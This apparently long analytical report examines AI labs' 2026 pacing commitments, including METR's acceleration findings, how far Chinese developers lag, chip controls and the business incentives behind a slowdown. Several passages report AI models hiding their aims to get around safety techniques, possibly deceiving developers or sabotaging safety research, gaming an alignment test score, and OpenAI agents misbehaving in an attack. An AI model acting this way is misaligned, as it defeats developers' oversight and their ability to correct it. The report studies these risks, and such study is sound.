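2. Better methods come from both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow faster, the effective labour must rise by the square of the improvement, or about four to nine times.
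3. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster rate requires still more. Cotra's rough guess is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated about a twelvefold gain from their internal models. If either figure is roughly right, keeping the newest model from capability researchers for 14 days is a real sacrifice, though the previous model would still give them most of the benefit.

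*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's findings. Its other statements came closer to METR's view. In August it had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document made this claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration.

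Days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as before, with AI as a plausible cause. Constantin writes that by the end of the month the company had said it met the threshold. The threshold measures the speed of progress rather than harm. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

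METR's finding is embarrassing for a company whose chief executive had called for a slower pace, but it does not show that he broke his word. METR compared the year to October 2026 with earlier years, and only about the last seven weeks of that period came after his September essay. The comparison therefore mostly covers Anthropic's pace before the company promised to slow down. A comparable study in late 2027 would test the promise much better.

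Public scores don't show a slowdown either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. That was five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the old rate. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reported that this beat the earlier trend. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record.

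It is also too soon for the index to be a good test, because developers had probably done much of the work on these models before 12 September. In future the index could instead understate the pace of progress. If Anthropic keeps its best models to itself, the public record will rise more slowly even if the company's research doesn't slow down. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic's acceleration is much harder to see in its public models alone than when its internal models are included.

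The six-week delay is too small to reverse an acceleration of the size METR found. If a company progressing at twice its old rate stopped completely for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far that year as it used to. The delay will probably slow progress by less than this, because a company can keep improving its existing models while it waits to train the next. There is also little sign that the rest of the industry is giving up self-improvement. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap by its Gemini model.

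### The critics and the replies

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, argued on 12 September that a slowdown would let less scrupulous adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call for a slowdown was either an election stunt or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to get rules that suit them.

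The two complaints conflict, since a company that took the dare would give adversaries time. But the dare is a fair test, and Anthropic has gone some way towards passing it by delaying a model after the election, though no law or incident forced it to. Amodei's proposed rules would also apply to the leading companies and spare small ones, unlike the rules that regulatory capture usually produces, though they could still burden a challenger about to catch up.

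Anthropic's sacrifice is harder to measure. It announced the delay eleven days after a share sale that raised $81 billion. Its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but they rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. Perhaps they thought caution was good for business, as Johnson Wax had found with aerosols. If so, a company wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals to delay, though investors might react differently to a delay of a year.

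Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the strategy behind the promises. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. He says that when recruits turn down other companies and cite one of Anthropic's responsible practices as the reason, those companies almost always become more interested in it. By his account, a company can set an example from second place, but he admits that the strategy works best for the leader and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, which encourages others to race too. He considers even the best current safety practice woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading it justifies the acceleration.

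The events of 2026 partly support both. OpenAI followed Anthropic within days in promising to admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei's theory predicts. But evaluators are a fix, and a rival loses little by copying one. A better test is whether anyone will copy the delay to pretraining, which Anthropic announced only on 30 November.

They also disagree about stopping altogether. Amodei thinks a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, "we would stop". DuPont made a similar promise about CFCs in 1975 and, like Anthropic, kept for itself the decision about when the condition had been met. Embedded evaluators could make Anthropic's promise somewhat stronger, since outsiders would see some of the same evidence, but they could not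 force the company to stop. The law Amodei proposes would let regulators do so.

### Warning, commitment and compliance

The warning date for AI is even more open to argument than the one for leaded petrol. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". If that was the first warning, the industry took 61 years to promise restraint, but for most of that time nobody could have built such a machine. The pause letter of March 2023 is a fairer starting point because it concerned a particular kind of work that companies were then doing. The commitment of September 2026 came almost three and a half years after that letter. The biologists were faster, taking ten months from the Singer-Söll letter to the moratorium, and DuPont was much slower. An advocate for the companies could start with their employees'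 statement of July 2026 and get an interval of about two months.

There is no single compliance date yet, because the companies promised several things:

| Measure | Type | Commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Fix | 12 September (Anthropic), followed within days by OpenAI | Anthropic has begun |
| Safety teams and outside auditors | Fix | 29 September (six companies) | Due by 31 December |
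| Later start to pretraining | Restraint | 30 November (Anthropic) | Under way until at least January |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research | Restraint | 30 November (Anthropic) | Announced as an experiment |
| Industry-wide limit on pace | Restraint | 12 September, in principle only | Not agreed |

The fixes are on course to arrive within months, which fits the hopeful argument about small industries. Anthropic's restraint also came quickly, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for pacing, but it is brief and the company can end it at any time. The biologists' moratorium took effect almost at once because it specified which experiments to postpone. On 12 September the AI companies' leaders endorsed slowing down without saying by how much, so it is not yet clear what would count as compliance.

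## How many AI developers would have to agree, and how soon could others catch up?

The leaders who endorsed a slower pace in September 2026 didn't settle how many other companies would have to join them. The number ranges from three to several dozen, depending on what one counts and how long the slowdown lasts.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Four other American companies build their own models: xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. The six signatories of the White House accord are all of these companies except Amazon, so the accord covers nearly every important American developer and their main chip supplier, Nvidia.

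The list is longer in China. Gul names fifteen developers there and thinks there are dozens, some with unlikely origins. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that was among the three most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month. Popularity there is weak evidence of capability. Most of the fifteen are probably no threat to OpenAI today, but it is hard to tell which of them might be in a year.

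Another way to count is by computing power, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese developer Moonshot used roughly a tenth as many for Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but if it is about right, a limit that covered only the owners of the biggest data centres would apply to the first developer to reach a new level of capability but not to those that follow with far less computing power.

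### Which count matters?

For most safety fixes, agreement among three companies would be a good start. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each monitor their agents better, those agents become safer whatever Moonshot does, just as Toyota's brakes worked even when Kia was late with its own. Fixes against deliberate misuse are an exception, because an attacker can use a model from any company that hasn't adopted them, or remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

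A slowdown has to include every developer that could reach the leaders' level before it ends, so a longer slowdown needs more of them to agree. Epoch AI's scores from spring 2026 give a rough idea of which developers those would be. The table compares models from four other developers with earlier models from the three leaders.

| Developer | Model | Score | Earlier model at or above that level | Months behind, at least |
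|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview), 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8 |

On these figures, the three leaders could agree on a six-week delay among themselves. They would need Meta to join for a delay much longer than two months, and at least two Chinese companies for one longer than five months. The scores have margins of error of several points, so the exact order is unreliable. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have beaten GPT-5, and Z.ai might have looked less than five months behind instead of eight.

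### How far behind are the followers?

American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure. Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been closer. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its index, up from its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. Even the newer figures are hard to reconcile with each other, because the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months.

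The estimated lag also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post using 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, perhaps without meaning to, so the longer lag is probably closer to the truth.

Newer reports give mixed evidence on how soon others could catch up. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Moonshot's latest model took 93 days to match one American closed model, but on a different index it was still 11 to 12 points behind the best ones. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. Caixin Global (2026) had reported a similar figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford's annual AI Index. But a small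 percentage gap can still mean a long delay. The 8-point gap on Epoch's index is only about 5 percent of a leading model's score.

The lag also differs by skill. In July 2026, on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But in cyberattack tests by the American and British governments' AI institutes, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). In one of the tests, a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). If the purpose of slowing down is to prevent another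 attack like the one on Hugging Face, the cyber gap probably matters more than the general one.

All these comparisons mainly use released models. If Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger unreleased models, the followers are further behind than they appear.

### How much time can the leaders buy?

Suppose the leaders would reach some dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed. They halve their pace to use the extra time for safety research, so they now expect to get there in 24 months. Chinese developers are seven months behind and don't slow down.

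1. Without the slowdown, the followers would have reached the dangerous level in month 12 + 7 = 19. The leaders' decision doesn't change that.
2. The leaders' advantage shrinks by half a month every month, so the followers draw level in month 14.
3. If the leaders then return to full speed, both groups reach the dangerous level in month 19. If the leaders keep to their slower pace, the followers get there alone.

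Either way, the world gains seven months instead of the 12 that the leaders planned. Other lags give these results:

| Followers' lag | Leaders would arrive | Followers arrive | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Month 24 | Month 14 | 2 months |
| 4 months | Month 24 | Month 16 | 4 months |
| 7 months | Month 24 | Month 19 | 7 months |
| 14 months | Month 24 | Month 26 | 12 months |

The leading companies can't gain more time than the followers' lag. Amodei hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two", which is longer than most estimates of China's lag, so the leading companies probably can't gain that much time alone. The two-month row roughly matches Meta's position in April, so an agreement among only the top three might fail long before China caught up.

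The calculation assumes that followers progress independently. If they mostly copy the leaders, they will slow down too, and the leaders could gain the whole 12 months. But followers might also speed up, for instance by hiring researchers or winning customers who are tired of waiting. Whether a slowdown can work therefore depends partly on how much China's developers rely on American chips and models.

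### Can the United States lengthen the lag?

Washington has tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips. The developers had been able to use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing any. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips overseas.

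A developer falls further behind every day until its next release. If Moonshot is four months behind when it releases a model and takes six months to produce the next, its lag grows from four months to ten, for an average of seven. If the next one takes 12 months, the lag grows from four months to 16, for an average of ten. Doubling the interval would add about three months to the average lag, provided that each new model is as close to the frontier as before. China's overall lag would grow by less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released a strong model in the meantime, so having many developers protects the country against trouble at any one of them.

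Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If that is the total lag, it is only two months more than Epoch's average since 2023. Chip controls also have limits. Gul reports that Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips.

The ozone treaty's trade restrictions also penalised outsiders, but a country could escape them by joining. Chip controls apply to Chinese companies whether or not they slow their AI development. The controls may delay China, but they give it no reason to choose to slow down, and they may make it less willing to talk. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new rule among the threats to the thaw between the two governments.

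The other dispute is about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is usually cheaper than discovering how to get good answers independently. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing products.

American officials treat distillation as theft. A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended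 distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

If the American view is right and Chinese developers owe most of their progress to American models, they will have less to copy when American companies slow down, so China is a weaker reason not to slow down. The stronger their own research is, the more likely they are to catch up during a slowdown. The range of developers and the model trained on Chinese chips suggest that Chinese developers wouldn't stop altogether, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much they would slow. Anthropic's pause in general releases may lengthen the lag a little as a side effect, because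 outsiders can't distil a model they can't query.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

If the US and Chinese governments could each bind their own companies, a joint slowdown would need only two parties. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December. They have agreed to talk about AI, but their governments' accounts only partly match.

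| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (September) | Agreed; next exchange by November | Agreed; next exchange in November |
| A channel for communicating about AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (September) | The White House said that the leaders agreed on the term | Uses "AI" |
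| Guardrails (November) | Trump said that both agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
| Humans in military decisions made with AI (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders agreed | In no written statement after the talks |

The September commitments are the firmest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences from the White House and China's State Council, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms the dialogue and the channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the claim of an agreement on terminology to the White House.

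The November claims are vaguer. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the day after the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America did not find it in either government's written statements, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

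An incident channel could be valuable because each government might learn of a dangerous failure at the other's companies before it spread. It also doesn't slow AI development in either country, which is probably why they could agree on it. None of the reported agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, which a long slowdown by the leading American developers would require.

### Was it easier to catch up in 1974 or 1988?

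The CFC industry had a handful of major producers and was about as concentrated as frontier AI is now. But DuPont's rivals already knew how to make the same chemicals. AI developers that are behind have to work out how to build a model as good as the leaders', or copy one, which gives the leaders a lead of a few months that DuPont didn't have.

DuPont's position was easier in another way. Each tonne of CFCs adds to the damage to the ozone layer, so one producer stopping helps until the others expand. The danger Amodei describes depends more on the most capable system anyone builds, so the leaders' restraint protects people much less once a follower reaches the level where they stopped.

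No count exists of the laboratories that could splice genes in 1974, but none of them could have kept a lead for long. When Berg's laboratory held back alone, Cohen and Boyer passed it in a little over a year, and their method was so simple that others could then catch up almost immediately. The moratorium therefore needed nearly every laboratory to join. Frontier AI needs chips and data centres that few organisations can afford, so anyone seeking a slowdown today would have fewer potential competitors to persuade than the biologists had, but some of those competitors answer to a rival government.

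## Does an AI developer have a profitable alternative to racing?

CFCs brought in 2 percent of DuPont's revenue when it decided to stop making them. In 1974, biologists put off certain recombinant DNA experiments for seven months, most of which they hadn't started. Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their money from AI models, so a long slowdown would put their whole business at risk. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, in which customers pay for the amount of data the models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

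### What the companies have at stake

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's latest results. The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026), except those for its spending plans, which come from Quartz (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
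| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments | $895 billion | About $600 billion by 2030 |
| Stock market listing | November 2026 | Postponed to 2027 |

The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, because each decides what to leave out of its adjusted result and Anthropic counts sales through partners in full, which makes its revenue look larger. Without its adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought at short notice. OpenAI's growth may have stalled. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reports that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

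The companies' spending commitments make it harder to slow down, because most of the money is for data centres and computing power that they ordered expecting growth. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's spending commitments fall due before the end of 2030. That is roughly $105 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Anthropic expected to have about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sale, which gives it some time, but its sales must still grow a great deal.

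A short delay may cost less than these sums suggest. Chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers, and Anthropic was short of computing power and paying high prices for more. Postponing pretraining until January may therefore reduce its spending on extra computing power, offsetting some of the cost of the delay. The main risk of a longer delay is losing customers to rivals.

Investors have also become more nervous. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Much of the industry's building depends on debt, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). A developer short of money is less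 able to afford to delay a product, but if lenders stop paying for data centres, the race may slow without any agreement.

Anthropic can lawfully give up profit for safety. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board, and a company set up by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders therefore can't easily order Anthropic to go faster, though they can refuse to give it more money.

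Having another source of income evidently isn't enough to make a company slow down. Google and SpaceX have large businesses besides AI models, so a smaller share of their business is at stake than at Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet neither has announced a delay, while Anthropic and OpenAI have both put off work. Google may see AI as a threat to its search business, in which case more than its AI revenue is at stake.

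### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 may not have been a financial sacrifice for safety. Altman said that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). But in June, almost three months earlier, OpenAI was reportedly already considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*).

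Private investors have since been less eager than OpenAI hoped. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had raised about $11 billion by then, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026). Altman may have meant what he said about safety, but OpenAI also had a financial reason to wait, so the postponement is poor evidence that it will accept a loss.

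Anthropic has faced the opposite criticism. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Selling shares doesn't itself make AI more dangerous, and the money can pay for safety research. But Anthropic now has public shareholders who expect a profit from almost $900 billion of spending.

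### Could today's models be the substitute?

A CFC substitute cooled the same refrigerator with little or no damage to the ozone layer, and DuPont expected to charge several times as much for it. An AI equivalent would have to do the same work for customers without the danger and earn a developer at least as much as racing.

One possible alternative to racing is to keep selling current models, since pacing restricts only future ones. DuPont, by contrast, had to stop selling CFCs altogether. But an AI model loses value when a rival releases a better one. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47 percent in the third. Lower prices for new model versions and discounts to customers reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, and competitors' price cuts may have been partly responsible.

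Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, connects the slower growth with a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with rivals' in practical use. The slowdown doesn't prove this, because a company of that size couldn't have kept growing at 144 percent a quarter anyway. If Mowshowitz is right, customers noticed a difference in capability within months. Selling current models is then profitable only as long as competitors also stick to their current models.

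Mowshowitz also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Amodei wants the law to slow down that activity. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would not pace its work alone. A month later, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks on its own. He was therefore too pessimistic about a short delay, but this one hardly changes the plan he describes.

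### The race to the top

A more promising substitute would be a safer model that customers prefer. Amodei's "race to the top" partly depends on this preference. He says customers, like recruits, sometimes push rivals to match Anthropic's good practices. He also expects published risk analyses to help the public oversee the industry. Amodei accepts that competition can drive companies to cut corners, but he thinks people underestimate the effect of good examples, which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

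The best precedent is the training that turned language models into useful assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that people rated highly. Raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used in the original training. It made the model more helpful, more truthful and less toxic, so every developer had a commercial reason to copy it, and no government had to ban the older kind of model.

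Businesses still want more reliable AI. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports that in a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, 55 percent of organisations named reliability and hallucination (a model making things up) as their top difficulty in adopting generative AI. Fifty-three percent cited privacy and security. A developer that solved these problems could probably win customers from one that didn't.

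An accident could also be very expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that a harmful event might bring lawsuits and drive customers away, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This gives a company a selfish reason to prevent accidents. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, so it has no further financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse than the one that would bankrupt it. Mowshowitz likewise considers liability vital but not enough on its own.

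The evidence about recruitment is suggestive but not independent, because the recruits who praise Anthropic's practices to its rivals do so at Amodei's request. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want Anthropic to hire them, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

A reputation for safety can also deter customers. Anthropic warned investors that its views on safety could lead to "political backlash" and disproportionate regulation (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

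### What customers can't see

Customers notice when a model invents a legal case or deletes the wrong file, but they are much less likely to notice that it would deceive its developer if it could get away with it. A misaligned model might serve a bank well for years because the bank's work never prompts it to misbehave. The bank would therefore have no reason to pay more for a model without that flaw, even if the flaw might one day harm everyone.

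Customers have even less influence over what happens inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could undermine this work or introduce flaws into later models. No customer buys the model at that stage, so market pressure hardly applies to the danger that worries Amodei most.

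The developer may not know either. Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that this might reduce its ability to measure their alignment. DuPont's task was much easier because a chemist could establish that a substitute contained no chlorine and so could not destroy ozone the way CFCs did.

### What alignment training costs, and what it can't promise

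Some recent alignment methods look cheap. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, misbehaviour fell to about zero. The test situations were very different from the training, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a list of correct answers. It also helped to train them on stories of well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why.

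The researchers also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A company that only wanted a good score to show customers could take this shortcut, and customers who saw only the score couldn't tell whether the model had really improved.

Anthropic published the method, so a competitor could copy it without repeating the research. The competitor would have to produce its own examples, add them to its training and test the result on its own models, but this would probably cost little compared with building a frontier model. Cheap copying is good for safety, but it means Anthropic can't charge extra for the technique for long, unlike DuPont, whose CFC substitutes were hard to make.

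It also can't honestly offer the technique as a complete remedy. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who identified one kind of training that carried over unusually well to one test and another that didn't. But a score of about zero on fictional dilemmas doesn't guarantee that a newer model with more power and a real opportunity to misbehave would do as well.

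The cost of filters against misuse is easier to estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that screens users' requests and Claude's replies for dangerous material, such as help with chemical weapons. The system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that a redesigned version needed only about 1 percent more computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At that level of spending, the older filter would add about $2.1 billion and the newer one about $90 million. Both sums are too high, because part of the money went on training, which doesn't use the filter. But the comparison shows that engineering can make an expensive fix cheap, as when AT&T found a cheap way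 to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

### Has any developer given up revenue?

Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", but he gives no figures. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't.

The clearest case concerns how customers use Anthropic's models rather than how fast the company builds them. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War also labelled the company a national security risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label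 in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic lost government work and warned investors that other customers might hold back too. Its third-quarter revenue was still about twelve times that of a year earlier. The refusal shows that Anthropic will turn down a powerful customer, but it came when demand exceeded the company's computing capacity.

Anthropic's pause in general releases is closer to the restraint Amodei wants, because it keeps new products from most paying customers. The cost will be easier to judge if the pause continues after a rival releases a better product.

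### Which measures could pay for themselves?

A hypothetical company sells $100 of AI services each quarter and keeps 40 cents of every dollar after paying for computing. A new model would raise its sales to $140 a quarter, or $560 over the next year. The company could add a safety monitor that costs $1 a quarter or release the model one quarter late. If only this company delays, it also loses $20 of sales to a rival in each quarter of that year.

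| Measure | Sales lost in the year | Profit lost | Extra sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $0 | $4 | $10, or 2% of planned sales |
| One-quarter delay by every company | $40 | $16 | $40, or 7% |
| One-quarter delay by this company alone | $120 | $48 | $120, or 21% |

The monitor pays for itself if a few careful customers choose the company because of it. To break even, a company that delayed alone would have to attract more than ten times as much extra business as the monitor did, from customers who must wait for the better model. If all the companies agreed to delay, the cost to each would fall by two-thirds, but each would still lose money. The example leaves out savings on computing, which could make a short delay cheaper.

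DuPont expected to make more money once governments restricted CFCs, which gave it a stronger incentive to accept restrictions than a low cost of compliance would have. AI developers could have a similar incentive for safeguards that customers or regulators can check, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection against hackers. If the law required these safeguards, careless developers could no longer undercut careful ones by skipping them, and a developer that already had good versions would gain an advantage. For alignment, the incentive applies only to faults that customers notice, unless someone finds a test for hidden faults that buyers and regulators can trust.

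DuPont could offer its customers another refrigerant, but an AI developer that supports a long slowdown can only ask its customers to make do with the models they have. The leading companies might still support a legal limit on everyone, since it would protect them from being overtaken and ease the pressure to cut prices. A company trying to catch up would have less reason to agree. Karpf objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and the law Amodei wants would make rivals adopt practices that Anthropic has already begun. DuPont's position in 1986 was also self-serving and still helped to produce a treaty, but DuPont had a substitute to sell.

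## Can AI developers agree on the danger and check one another?

The biologists of 1974 put off some experiments for seven months because colleagues they trusted thought the work might be dangerous. They had no measurements, and most of Berg's committee privately thought there was little or no risk. DuPont, which had a product to lose, wanted measurements. It gave up CFCs only after the Ozone Trends Panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that ozone was already thinning. An AI developer that slowed down for years would be risking its main business, so it will probably want evidence at least as good as DuPont had.

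The nearest equivalent so far is an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It showed that AI agents can misbehave together on a large scale, but not how likely they are to cause a disaster.

### The attack on Hugging Face

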